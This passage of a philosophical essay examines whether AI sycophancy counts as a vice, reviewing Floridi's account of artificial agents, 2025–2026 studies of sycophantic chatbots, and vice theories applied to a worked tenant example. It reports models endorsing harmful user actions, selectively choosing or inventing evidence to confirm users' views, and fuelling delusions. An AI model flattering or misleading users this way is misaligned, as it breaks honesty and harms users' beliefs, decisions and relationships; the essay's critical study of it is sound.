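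Floridi then calls an agent a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. He imagines observing two agents, H and W, through a hospital's security camera. Both respond to patients, make flexible decisions and revise their methods from experience. H kills a patient and W cures her. One is human and the other artificial, but at this level of abstraction an observer can't tell which is which. Floridi concludes that both are moral agents.

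Critics might object that a machine has no goals, no intentional states (such as wanting or believing) and no freedom. Floridi answers that machines can pursue goals, and that they are free in the limited sense that they could have acted differently. He considers intentional states unnecessary for moral agency, partly because we can't observe them directly in anyone.

Floridi takes more seriously the objection that nobody can hold a machine responsible. He agrees that it would be ridiculous to scold a phone app, but he distinguishes responsibility from accountability. An agent is accountable for something good or evil if it is the source. To be responsible, and so deserve praise or blame, it also needs the right intentional states. Oedipus was accountable for killing his father but not responsible, because he had tried to avoid it. Search-and-rescue dogs are accountable for saving lives,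 even though the search is a game to them.

"Accountable" is misleading here, since it suggests that the agent could answer for what it did. Floridi and Sanders mean little more than that the agent caused it. They give such cases their own category because, as they had already argued in *Artificial Evil*, harm done by autonomous programs doesn't fit the traditional division between moral evil, which humans produce, and natural evil, such as earthquakes and floods.

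To decide whether an agent is good or evil, they use a threshold. In Floridi's version, a function f takes the values of the observed features and returns a number, and the agent is good as long as

f(observed features) ≤ t,

where t is a tolerance that human beings choose by ethical judgement. For an email filter, f could be the percentage of messages it sorts wrongly. If people set t at 1% and the filter missorts 30 messages in every 1,000, it is a bad agent at 3%. Nobody has to blame it. Floridi suggests that people modify, isolate or delete such programs, much as they build higher banks to stop a river from flooding.

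*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* does not offer a theory of vice. By its definition, an agent is evil if even one action violates the threshold, whereas a vice has to be a lasting trait. But suppose the filter persistently discards messages from a clinic, so that patients miss their appointments. The filter then has a stable disposition that does systematic harm. A consequence-based theorist who required only agency in Floridi and Sanders's sense would have to say that it has a vice. Driver would deny this because the filter has no mind.

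*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) objects that Floridi and Sanders rely on the user's view of a program. It considers an agent controlled by a table of rules that the agent cannot modify. The table distinguishes the agent from a human being at the designer's level of abstraction. The paper concludes that such an agent is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for its behaviour.

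Floridi's chapter suggests a reply. Users of modern software usually can't see its code, so a level of abstraction that hides the code suits them. There may also be no single designer to hold responsible, because teams build programs from ready-made components and other people maintain them for years. The first point is weak, since whether a filter is a moral agent should hardly depend on whether its owner can read the code. The second is better, but it shows only that responsibility may be hard to assign, and a whole company might still be responsible.

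Floridi and Sanders can also accept the objection's claim that a program's designers are responsible for the harm it causes. On their view, the program can still be accountable for that harm, so the designers' responsibility doesn't show that the program is not a moral agent. If understanding how a program works were enough to rule out agency, a complete science of the brain might rule it out for humans too. Floridi mentions that some philosophers expect science to model people as automata one day, while others think this is impossible in principle.

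Brey (2014) prefers not to attribute moral agency to artefacts. He calls them "moral factors", meaning parts of a network of people and things that have moral implications. The term would cover both the filter and the faulty thermometer without implying that either has a character. Brey allows that future robots may deliberate about moral questions and so come to resemble human moral agents, but he expects them still to lack important features of full human agency.

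## Evidence from 2025 and 2026 on the harm done by sycophantic models

A consequence-based case against sycophantic models requires better evidence than Hume offered against fasting. The evidence must show that the models' sycophancy systematically does harm and that the harm outweighs the benefits. Several experiments now provide evidence about the harm, but far fewer compare it with the benefits.

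### The update that OpenAI withdrew

Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update of April 2025, its automated tests looked good. The small number of users who received the update in an A/B test, which compares responses to the new and old versions, also seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because users had responded well. Two days after completing the release, the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. Restoring the earlier version then took about 24 hours.

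According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a few days exposed a great many people to a model that, by OpenAI's account, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. But OpenAI did not estimate in either statement how many people the update harmed, or how badly. The episode is better evidence that users' approval is a poor test of whether a model is good for them. The kind financial adviser would also pass that test, because her clients enjoy their meetings with her.

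### Advice about quarrels

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports how often models side with their users and how this affects people. The researchers counted how often each of 11 models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, endorsed something the user had done or planned to do. The prompts included 3,027 requests for everyday advice and 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. Another 2,000 came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and strangers vote on whether they were in the wrong. All 2,000 were posts where the vote had gone against the writer.

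On the everyday questions, human answers endorsed the person's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher on average. That must mean percentage points, because the technology news site The Decoder puts the 11 models 38 to 55 points above the human rate. The models therefore endorsed about 87% of the actions, more than twice the human rate. The paper's headline figure, that models affirm users "49% more often than humans", understates the gap. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of the Reddit posts and endorsed 47% of the harmful actions.

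These rates exclude replies that took no clear side. A typical model took a side on about 885 of the everyday questions and 1,432 of the harmful statements. If its other replies were noncommittal, it openly endorsed only about one in ten of all the harmful statements, which is still a large number.

Cheng and colleagues tested how sycophantic replies affect people in three preregistered experiments, with hypotheses and analyses recorded in advance, on 2,405 people living in the United States. In two of the experiments, with 804 and 801 participants, people imagined themselves as someone Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a quarrel. They read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour, then rated on a seven-point scale how far they were in the right and how willing they would be to apologise or otherwise repair things. In the other experiment, 800 people recalled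 a real quarrel and discussed it with a model over eight turns. The sycophantic version of this model endorsed people about as often as leading commercial models do.

In the imagined quarrels, people who read an endorsement rated themselves 2.04 and 1.53 points more in the right than people who read criticism. In the real quarrels, the difference was 1.04 points, or about 25%. Those who read an endorsement were also less willing to repair the relationship, by 1.45 and 1.03 points in the imagined quarrels and by 0.49 points, or about 10%, in the real ones. When participants wrote letters to the other person, 75% of the letters written after criticism contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% after endorsement.

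A warm tone made no significant difference to these judgments. People trusted the reply less when the researchers said that an AI rather than a person had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

Participants also preferred the sycophantic replies, rating them 9–15% higher in quality and saying they were about 13% more likely to come back with similar questions. A news report from Stanford (2026) suggests that people may not notice the flattery because the models rarely told users outright that they were right, and instead expressed approval in neutral, academic language. When one user admitted pretending to be unemployed for two years to test a girlfriend, the model called this "unconventional" and attributed it to a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

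The experiments have important limits. They compared endorsement only with criticism, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people humbler, rather than from endorsement making them more self-righteous. In the experiment on real quarrels, nobody knew who had been in the wrong, so some participants who became surer of themselves may have been right, and some who became readier to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. The ratings also measure only intentions, and many people who intend to apologise never do.

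### Which people to compare models with

In July 2026 *Science* published a letter by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. Meng accepts that the experiments establish a causal link between how developers train models and how people behave, but questions the human baselines. The blog post *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026) quotes Meng as saying that highly rated online comments and expert answers may not reflect ordinary social life, where people are likely to be sycophantic too. Strangers on Reddit can tell a man that he behaved badly without risking a friendship.

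In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues agree that no single baseline is right, because people use the same model as an adviser, editor, assistant and neutral outside opinion. They chose people with no stake in the quarrel as their baseline because users often see AI as an objective outsider. Their findings also held when they replaced Reddit users with paid online workers. They leave open whether friends' answers would be closer to or further from the models' answers.

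Meng's objection weakens the claim that models are more sycophantic than people, but it applies much less to the three experiments, which compared the effects of one reply with those of another. A model's flattery could still be harmful even if a friend's flattery also made people less willing to apologise.

Sycophancy can also be detected without a human baseline. *When the market asks no price* cites results from ELEPHANT, a test of how far models protect a user's self-image. When given each side of the same moral conflict, models affirmed both in 48% of cases. Both parties are sometimes blameless, but probably not that often.

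### How agreement misleads careful people

One might expect a person who reasons well to be safe from all this. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show mathematically why she might not be. They consider someone who updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, which says that her confidence in a hypothesis h, after seeing evidence d, should be proportional to how strongly h predicted d, multiplied by her earlier confidence:

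p(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) × p(h).

When a person puts forward a hypothesis h\*, a sycophantic source gives her evidence drawn from p(d | h\*), the data expected if h\* were true, instead of evidence drawn from the world as it is, as an honest source would. She doesn't know the evidence was chosen this way, so she treats it as independent support for h\*.

Suppose there are only two hypotheses, A and B. Users think them equally likely, but A is true. A test comes out positive 80% of the time if A is true and 20% of the time if B is true. With an honest source, users end up 68% confident of A on average (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). With a sycophantic source, they end up 68% confident, on average, of whichever hypothesis they happened to suggest. If half suggest each, users become surer of their own suggestions, but their average confidence in A stays at 50%.

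Batista and Griffiths prove that this holds in general. Confidence after the conversation equals confidence before it when averaged over the hypotheses people might propose and the evidence they would then receive. But if the source keeps drawing evidence from one person's hypothesis, her confidence climbs towards certainty. This happens even if the source never praises her and she doesn't engage in wishful thinking.

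Researchers tested the idea on 557 people with a version of a puzzle that Peter Wason devised in 1960. A chatbot running on GPT-5.1 showed each player the numbers 2-4-6 and asked for the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but people may be tempted to guess something narrower, such as "goes up by two". Players made three guesses and saw a new set of numbers after each of the first two. Some chatbots were instructed to choose sets that fitted the player's guess, such as 8-10-12, and others to choose sets that broke it, such as 2-8-14. Others used a fixed list of random even numbers. The default chatbot had no instructions about which examples to choose.

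| How the chatbot chose examples | Players who found the rule | Average change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To break the player's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the player's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default behaviour | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The default chatbot therefore affected people much as the deliberately confirming one did. Players who saw random examples found the rule five times as often as those with the default chatbot. However, discovery rates did not differ significantly between players who saw examples that fitted their guess and those who saw examples that broke it. Of the players who saw random examples, 16.1% left before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those who saw fitting examples. This makes the changes in confidence less exact but is unlikely to explain a gap of 62 points.

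A fifth chatbot was told to make players feel intelligent and correct but was given no instructions about examples. Of its players, 11.8% found the rule, about twice the share with the default chatbot. This difference may be chance, since each group had roughly a hundred people, but it gives no sign that praise kept people from the answer. Batista and Griffiths suggest that models may interpret a request for help with a hypothesis as a request to verify it, so the default chatbot may not have been trying to please anyone.

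In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to much worse cases. They describe Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, who began using a chatbot for office work. Within weeks he believed that he was living in a false universe, and on the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. The Human Line Project had documented almost 300 such cases, and press reports had linked serious ones to at least 14 deaths.

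Chandra and colleagues simulate a user who is deciding, for example, whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. She starts out 50% confident in each view. In each round she expresses one of them, with a probability equal to her confidence in it. The chatbot then looks at two facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth, and reports one. With probability π, it reports whatever best supports the view she has just expressed, making something up if necessary. Otherwise it picks a fact at random and reports it truthfully. She assumes that it always picks at random and reports truthfully. Each report multiplies her odds on the view it supports by 3/2, so once one view has had 12 more reports than the other, her confidence in it is above 99%.

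The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of several values of π. The user hardly ever became 99% confident of the falsehood when the chatbot was never sycophantic (π = 0), but did so in half the conversations when it always was (π = 1). Even π = 0.1 raised the rate significantly. A chatbot that made things up at random did less damage than one that made things up to agree with her.

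Two remedies helped but did not solve the problem. Preventing the chatbot from lying lowered the rate, but the chatbot could still mislead the user by choosing which truths to mention. Warning the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic also lowered the rate. She could then estimate π during the conversation, and she usually noticed the sycophancy when π was 0.6 or more. At lower values, the chatbot was honest often enough to keep some of her trust. When Chandra and colleagues combined the remedies, a warned user did worse with a chatbot that never lied than with one that did, probably because selective truths are harder to detect.

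These results come from simulations, so they do not prove that the same thing happens to real users. The simulated user has no other source of information, such as a doctor, a newspaper or a sceptical friend, and the researchers chose the numbers because they seemed plausible. But the simulations do show that someone can arrive at a false belief this way without reasoning badly. Real people may be less careful than the simulated user, though most of them also have other people to talk to.

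In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied real conversations about politics in three experiments with 3,285 people. Brief chats with a sycophantic model made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chats with a disagreeable one had the opposite effect. Sycophantic models also made people more inclined to think they were better than average on qualities such as intelligence and empathy. Participants considered the sycophantic models unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased.

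In the last of these experiments, some of the chatbots gave facts about the topic, while others only validated the person's view or disagreed with it (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*). One-sided facts explained most of the change in attitudes, and validation explained how much people enjoyed the chat.

These experiments do not show that people lost knowledge, because a more extreme opinion about gun control is not necessarily less accurate. But their results fit well with those of the number puzzle and the simulations. In all three, the selection of evidence seems to cause most of the harm. If so, merely training a model to stop complimenting users might make it less pleasant without making it much less harmful.

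### Comfort and null results

Most of this research concerns single conversations. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying Over Time* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five preregistered studies with 3,075 people, including one that lasted three weeks and used a sample representative of the US population. Sycophantic AI gave people emotional support immediately and kept making them feel good in the moment. But the researchers found no increase in participants' intellectual humility or their connection to the people in their lives, two benefits that support from other people typically brings.

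As the title says, dealing with other people also came to feel more effortful and less satisfying. This is worrying because friends and family are the obvious protection against a flattering chatbot. They can tell a user he is being unreasonable, but only if he still wants to talk to them.

Some users greatly value the comfort that sycophantic models give. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that many people used ChatGPT for accessible therapeutic support, and that some defended its validation by citing principles of psychotherapy. Others lost motivation when they realised it had flattered their work. *Characterizing the spiral*, a paper on delusions associated with AI, notes that people who use chatbots for their mental health describe kind, validating replies as positive. It also cites research in which users talked for longer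 when chatbots endorsed their delusions, so continued use is weak evidence that a chatbot is doing someone good.

Sycophancy may not always keep people talking, either. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an objective chatbot, an unmodified one, a mildly sycophantic one and a strongly sycophantic one. The number of exchanges per discussion hardly varied, from 3.28 to 3.57, and the strongly sycophantic chatbot had the fewest. How often people changed their opinions did not differ significantly either, although there was a significant difference once the researchers took the direction of the changes into account. Participants rated the objective chatbot as less respectful than the strongly sycophantic one (3.66 compared with 4.47). Cheng and colleagues' participants said they would come back to a sycophantic model, but these results give some reason to check whether people do.

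Evidence from education is suggestive but weaker. *How AI sycophancy shapes learner autonomy in digitalized learning* found that students who saw their AI tutor as sycophantic also tended to depend on it more and to study less independently. This is only a correlation, and students who already rely heavily on a tutor may have more chances to notice it flattering them.

### When agreement is excessive

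A model may agree with a user to flatter her, because it has learned something from her, or because it doesn't know the answer. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) exclude ignorance in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* by asking each question twice, once with a mistaken belief from the user and once without. Questions that a model gets wrong both times cancel out, which leaves the answers that changed when the user expressed the belief.

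*Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) also measures partial deference. Its example is an employee who is nearly certain that a deal will fail but tells an optimistic boss that there is still hope. The employee has moved towards the boss's view without endorsing it.

They took 349 factual claims and had AI models write 32 prompts about each, in which the user sounded anything from sceptical to convinced. Other AI models then estimated v, how probable the user seemed to think the claim was, and c, how probable the reply made it sound. For each claim, the researchers fitted the line

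logit(c) = α + β × logit(v), where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)).

Here α reflects how favourable the model is to the claim regardless of the user's view, and β measures how much its replies shift towards that view. The Pander Score is the average β multiplied by 100. If a model with a score of 28 sounds 50% confident in a claim when the user is neutral, it would sound about 65% confident to a user who seemed 90% sure the claim was true, and about 35% confident to one who seemed 90% sure it was false.

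The researchers screened out prompts that contained new evidence and tested 18 models. They scored ordinary questions separately from instructions, such as a doctor's request for a report recommending discharge on the assumption that a patient's symptoms are harmless. They counted only instructions for which the truth of the assumption seemed important. These are some of the scores for the leading models of August 2026:

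| Model | Questions | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 28 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google) | 16 | 65 |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 14 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7 | 18 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 5 | 17 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 1 | 19 |

All 18 models deferred more when following instructions than when answering questions. Claude Fable 5's score on questions was not significantly different from zero, but it still often went along with doubtful assumptions when given a task. The rankings are more reliable than the exact scores, because one of the AI judges, used alone, gave every model a higher instruction score than the other did, by 6 to 34 points. The test covers only single replies in English.

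In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that factual sycophancy shares a mechanism with excessive praise or excessive validation of users' moral views. A model that scores low on factual sycophancy may therefore still give bad advice about quarrels.

A low sycophancy score may also be a sign of stubbornness, as Botas and colleagues acknowledge. Shapira and colleagues tested this by giving several models suggested answers, half of which were correct. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion 78% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 did so 21% of the time. When the suggestion came from a source that the prompt described as trustworthy, such as a textbook or an expert, the rates were 98% for Sonnet and 27% for Opus. Instructions to resist the user's opinions also made models less responsive to good sources.

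The researchers then identified 1,000 weights, out of billions of adjustable numbers, that helped two small open models give way to users, and set those weights to zero. This made the models less sycophantic and left their general abilities largely unaffected, but the models also accepted fewer corrections from credible sources. When the researchers searched separately for the weights behind accepting credible sources, they found about a third of the same 1,000.

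Some sycophancy may therefore be a side effect of a useful ability, at least until developers find a way to separate the two. A patient who tells a model that her doctor has changed the diagnosis usually wants the model to take this into account. If a developer reduced sycophancy by making the model ignore such statements, she might be worse off.

### Scale, regularity and net effect

The evidence that the harm is regular is fairly good. All 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested endorsed users' actions much more often than people did, and the effects on participants appeared in all three experiments, with both imagined and real quarrels. But the models tested included GPT-4o, which is now old, and the leading models of August 2026 differed greatly in how far they deferred on factual questions. Researchers would have to repeat the quarrel experiments with newer models to know whether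 the harm is still as regular.

The scale of the harm is harder to establish. A huge number of people are exposed to sycophantic models, and a shift of one point on a seven-point scale is a lot for a single conversation. However, none of these studies measures how many friendships sycophantic advice has ended or how many bad decisions it has caused. The Human Line Project's cases cannot be used to calculate a rate either, and some of the people involved might have developed delusions without a chatbot. Chandra and colleagues quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who pointed out that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people. Nobody knows whether the true share of users harmed is 0.1%, a tenth of that, or ten times that.

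The net effect of a sycophantic model depends on what we compare it with, as it did for the traits in Bradley's Horribleland. A candid model would also agree with users who are right, so the two models differ mainly when the user is wrong. There, the sycophantic model offers more comfort but leaves people more convinced they are right and less willing to apologise. The experiments on imagined quarrels tested such cases, and their results make it likely that sycophancy does net harm compared with candour, unless comfort is worth a great deal.

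It is much less certain whether a sycophantic model is worse than no chatbot at all. Even a sycophantic model gives many people correct answers, and it gives some lonely people company. Experiments in which the researchers choose quarrels where the user was at fault don't measure how often users are at fault in ordinary life, so they can't show whether the harm outweighs these benefits.

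## What each account says about a sycophantic model

Several writers have described AI sycophancy as a vice or something close to one. They disagree about whether the fault belongs to the model, the company that sells it, or the people whose ratings shaped it.

### Writers who speak of vice

In the paper *Programmed to please* (February 2026), the philosophers Cody Turner and Nir Eisikovits make the boldest claim, that AI sycophancy is a vice of the sort Aristotle described. According to a short summary of the paper, *Philosophical analysis of sycophancy as artificial vice rooted in RLHF* (2026), they regard AI as Aristotle's obsequious person, who aims only to please, and the companies that profit from it as flatterers. In the notice of a talk on the same subject, Bentley University's *Philosophy Research Colloquium*, Turner holds that AI sycophancy can be either obsequiousness or flattery.

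Attributing one failing to the model and the other to the company has some appeal. A firm might hire the kind financial adviser because her clients keep paying fees, in which case the firm would be the flatterer.

In *AI chatbots can prioritize flattery over facts*, a May 2026 article for general readers, Eisikovits and Turner call sycophancy an "algorithmic vice", but they also write that calling AIs sycophantic describes "their patterns of behavior, not their character traits". For Aristotle, a vice is a state of character, so a pattern of behaviour that isn't a character trait can't be a vice in his sense. They may mean only that the behaviour resembles one, but they don't explain.

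Most of Eisikovits and Turner's objections to sycophancy concern its effects, and a consequentialist could make them too. Leaders who hear only what they want to hear make dangerous decisions. People who are constantly told they are brilliant stop noticing their blind spots, and they pick up the wrong habits for dealing with other people, who are sometimes boring and often disagree. Eisikovits and Turner also think that flattery makes people suspicious, because they can't be sure that a very obliging companion means it. That may be true of human flatterers, but in the experiments on political conversations, participants thought the sycophantic chatbots were unbiased. The paper also calls the problem "distinctively intractable", which is doubtful for factual questions, since the best model of August 2026 hardly deferred to users on them.

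In the abstract of a conference talk, *Human-in-the-feedback-loop*, Humphreys (2025) asks whether pooling many people's preferences during training can produce a collective epistemic vice, and whether the resulting harmful traits could be "non-agential" vices of AI. Humphreys does not treat the model as an agent. In a journal article of the same month, *AI's Epistemic Harm* (2025), Humphreys argues that the biases of designers and crowds of paid raters can make models impede effective inquiry, which is close to Cassam's (2016) definition of intellectual vice.

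The abstract leaves its question open, and the answer isn't obvious. Suppose that each of a thousand raters slightly favours agreeable answers. None of them has much of a vice, but a reward model fitted to their pooled choices may also reward agreement, and training can then amplify this bias. The raters work separately and never commit to a shared aim, so on Fricker's 2009 account they only appear to have a collective vice. Even if they did have one, it would take a further argument to show that the model has it too, because what a group produces need not share the group's vice.

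In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) discusses a closely related fault, speaking confidently without knowing. In one example, a user asks a model for the time in Tokyo. The model has no access to a clock but gives a time to the minute, and apologises only when the user points this out. DeVilling calls this "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's technical sense, meaning speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. On this view, nobody has to intend the indifference, because it comes from training that rewards answers for how they strike raters.

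DeVilling's theory is more like a motive-based account than a consequence-based one, although it attributes no motives to the model. It locates the fault in a reward that doesn't depend on the truth, so a model trained this way would be producing bullshit even if its answers happened to be accurate. But the reward depends on the truth more than DeVilling claims. When Shapira and colleagues scored answers that agreed with the user and answers that corrected the user, the corrections earned a higher average reward on most of the prompts.

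DeVilling applies words such as "humility" to models, but only as names for "functional dispositions in output", and insists that bullshit is a way of producing statements, not a moral flaw. This avoids the question of whether a model has a character. But DeVilling gives no argument for why a bad functional disposition should be an epistemic vice rather than simply a defect.

### Effects alone

On the basic view that Hartman and Bronson start from, a sycophantic model has a vice if its sycophancy is a trait that does harm.

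A given version of a model behaves similarly across conversations, so it has lasting dispositions, at least in the sense that an email filter does. It is less clear that sycophancy is a single disposition. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* that the term has no consistent definition. Researchers have used it for agreeing with false claims, for excessive praise and for withholding criticism, and a model might do one of these without the others.

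It is sensible to judge each habit separately. The evidence against siding with users in their quarrels is fairly good, since Cheng and colleagues found that a single such conversation made people less willing to take responsibility. There is much less evidence that anyone is harmed when a model praises a bad poem.

Siding with users therefore probably has bad consequences compared with candour, though perhaps not compared with having no chatbot. If candour is the right standard, the habit is a vice on the basic view, and nothing more needs to be shown about the model. But the same reasoning implies that a hospital thermometer that reads one degree too low also has a vice.

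### Driver's conditions

Driver's theory of moral vice excludes the thermometer because a thermometer has no mind. The theory also excludes a language model if the model lacks a mind or a character, however much harm its sycophancy does. Whether language models have both is disputed, and no study of sycophancy's effects can settle the question.

The harm condition is also in dispute, though the evidence for it is better. On Hartman and Bronson's reading of Driver, preventing people from flourishing counts as bad. So if a man never apologises because a model told him he had nothing to apologise for, that counts against the model, even though nothing happened. The comfort he got from the conversation counts in the model's favour, but Driver says too little about flourishing to tell us how much comfort would make up for a lost friend.

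Driver doesn't require fault for moral vice, so a sycophantic model could be vicious even though it didn't choose its training. She was willing to call Phineas Gage vicious, though he didn't choose his injury.

Under Driver's rule, a trait's status depends on everyone who has that type of trait, which leads to the stranger result that chatbots could make human tact a vice. Suppose that people tactfully agree with one another a billion times a year and do 1 unit of good each time, while chatbots do it 10 billion times and do 1 unit of harm each time. If people and chatbots have the same trait, its average effect is (1 − 10)/11, or about −0.8 units, so it is a vice even in tactful people who have never used a chatbot.

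To avoid this, Driver can treat conversations with chatbots as a separate context, which seems reasonable if something about those conversations explains why agreement does more harm in them. Or she can use her rule about minds, which looked arbitrary when it excluded a pleasant smell, to argue that models have no character traits, so their conversations don't count towards the human average.

On Driver's theory, only a trait's effects in the actual world determine whether it is a vice. A developer might train an extremely sycophantic model, test it and delete it before anyone outside the company used it. The model would have done no harm, so its sycophancy would not be a vice. If we also count nearby possible worlds, it might be a vice, since the company could easily have released the model.

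### Bradley's comparison

Bradley asks whether a trait has worse consequences than the relevant alternatives. With people, we usually have to imagine the alternative, because we can't copy a kind adviser and make the copy differ only in being candid. Developers can come close to doing this with a model. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) describes how researchers retrained five models to sound warmer. The warmer versions made more factual errors than the originals and agreed more often with users' false beliefs.

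The warm manner therefore does worse on accuracy than its nearest alternative. This evidence is unusually direct for such a comparison, and the alternative is realistic because a company could release either version. But Bradley would also count whatever good the warmth did. The researchers also trained the models to be warm, not sycophantic, so their result doesn't isolate the effects of agreement.

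The choice of alternative can still reverse the result. Wherever most users are right, a model that contradicted everyone would be worse than a sycophantic one, so sycophancy would be a virtue by comparison. Few people would want such a model, so it is probably not a relevant alternative, but Bradley's definition doesn't exclude it. As Hartman and Bronson report it, the definition also applies only to character traits, so it is no easier for a language model to satisfy than Driver's.

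### A hundred tenants

Accounts of epistemic vice count effects on people's beliefs, but they can imply different verdicts on the same conversations. Suppose 100 tenants each ask a model whether their landlord may keep their deposit, and the correct answer varies from case to case. Each tenant first says what she thinks, and 80 of them are right. Each is 80% confident, as she should be. The model agrees with all 100. They don't know that it agrees with everyone, and they treat it as a source that is right 90% of the time.

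By Bayes' rule, each tenant multiplies her odds of being right, which are 0.8/0.2 or 4 to 1, by the apparent strength of the new evidence, which is 0.9/0.1 or 9 to 1:

4 × 9 = 36, and 36/(36 + 1) ≈ 0.97.

All 100 tenants leave 97% confident, but only 80 are right. Like the users modeled by Batista and Griffiths and by Chandra and colleagues, the tenants reason correctly from a mistaken assumption about where the answers come from.

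Now suppose they had asked a candid model that really is right 90% of the time. It would have confirmed 72 of the 80 true beliefs and 2 of the 20 false ones. Those 74 tenants would also have been 97% confident, and 97% of them (72 of 74) would have been right. The model would have contradicted the other 26 tenants, of whom 18 were wrong and 8 were right. Their odds of being right would have fallen to 4 × 1/9, so they would have been about 31% confident in their original beliefs.

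In the table, each tenant counts as believing whatever she now thinks more likely. The table also gives the Brier score, a standard measure of how far people's confidence is from the truth. It is the average squared difference between each person's confidence in her original belief and the belief's truth value, which is 1 if the belief is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better.

| What the tenants consult | True beliefs | False beliefs | Brier score |
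|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 20 | 0.16 |
| A model that always agrees | 80 | 20 | 0.19 |
| A candid model, right 90% of the time | 90 | 10 | 0.07 |
| A model that always disagrees | 20 | 80 | 0.40 |

On Driver's account, as Dolin reports it, a trait is an intellectual vice only if it produces mostly false beliefs. By this test, the agreeable model's sycophancy is not a vice, because the model leaves tenants with four true beliefs for every false one. Arguably it produces no beliefs at all, since every tenant leaves with the belief she arrived with.

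The result depends on what the users already believe. If the tenants had asked about a point of law that most people get wrong, and only 30 of them had been right, the same model would have left 70 of them with false beliefs and 30 with true ones. It would then have met the condition about false beliefs, even though it behaved the same way.

Someone who likes the false-belief account could revise it to compare the agreeable model with the candid one, since the agreeable model leaves 10 more people in error. They could also revise it to count degrees of confidence, since the agreeable model makes the tenants less accurate, as measured by the Brier score, than they would be with no model.

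However, the result depends on the measure. The tenants' average confidence in the correct answer rises from 68% to 78% when they consult the agreeable model. But it would rise to 80% if somebody persuaded them all to be certain, so overconfidence raises this measure whenever most people are right.

Driver also requires an intellectual vice to be a character trait that deserves blame or criticism, so even a revised test of accuracy would not be enough.

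### Obstructing knowledge

Cassam cares whether the tenants have a right to be confident, as well as whether they are correct. That right requires both a reliable method and a rational basis. The tenants may have a rational basis, since the model might have answered their other questions well. But its agreement is worthless as evidence, because it would have agreed whatever they said.

This is easy to miss because the agreeable model told 80 of the 100 tenants the truth, which looks like a respectable record. But it did so only because those 80 tenants were already right. If 95 had been right, it would have told 95 of them the truth.

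If 80% confidence on these grounds is too little for knowledge, none of the tenants knew the answer to begin with. The candid model would have given 72 of them a true belief, high confidence and a reliable basis for it, which is roughly what Cassam requires for knowledge. The agreeable model gives none of them this combination. The tenants think they have learned something, but they have only become more confident. On this reading, the model's sycophancy obstructs knowledge even among the 80 tenants who were right, whereas on the false-belief account nothing is wrong with those 80 conversations.

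The case is less clear if some of the tenants already knew the answer. A tenant who has read the relevant law doesn't stop knowing what it says because a model agrees with her too readily. Her extra confidence is unearned, but her original reasons are as good as before. For tenants like her, the obstructivist needs to show a further harm.

One likely harm is that people stop checking their beliefs. Suppose tenants can ring a free, reliable advice line, and do so whenever they are less than 90% sure. All 100 would ring if there were no model, but none do after talking to the agreeable model. This would also count against the model on the false-belief account, because the advice line would have corrected 20 errors that now remain. The two accounts differ most when nobody was going to check anyway.

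Under the test that Li and colleagues propose, a model can be sycophantic even when it agrees with people who are right, because a loss of independence or scrutiny is enough. A model that agrees with all 100 tenants without considering their cases meets this test in every conversation.

### Whose knowledge

The tenants, like the kind adviser's clients, are the ones who go without knowledge, although Cassam says epistemic vices harm whoever has them. His definition might still cover both cases because it mentions the "sharing" of knowledge.

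It fits some sycophantic answers well. Suppose a model gives the correct answer about a deposit when a tenant asks neutrally, but the opposite answer when she gives her own view. The model seems to have had the answer and failed to pass it on, much like Cassam's long-winded expert.

"Sharing" is a less natural word if the tenant's remark changes the model's own estimate, because the model then no longer has a correct estimate to share. And if, as DeVilling holds, models do not possess knowledge in the way people do, they can't strictly share it. But the model still obstructs the tenant's attempt to gain knowledge, so an obstructivist who counts obstacles to anyone's gaining knowledge doesn't need to settle what models know.

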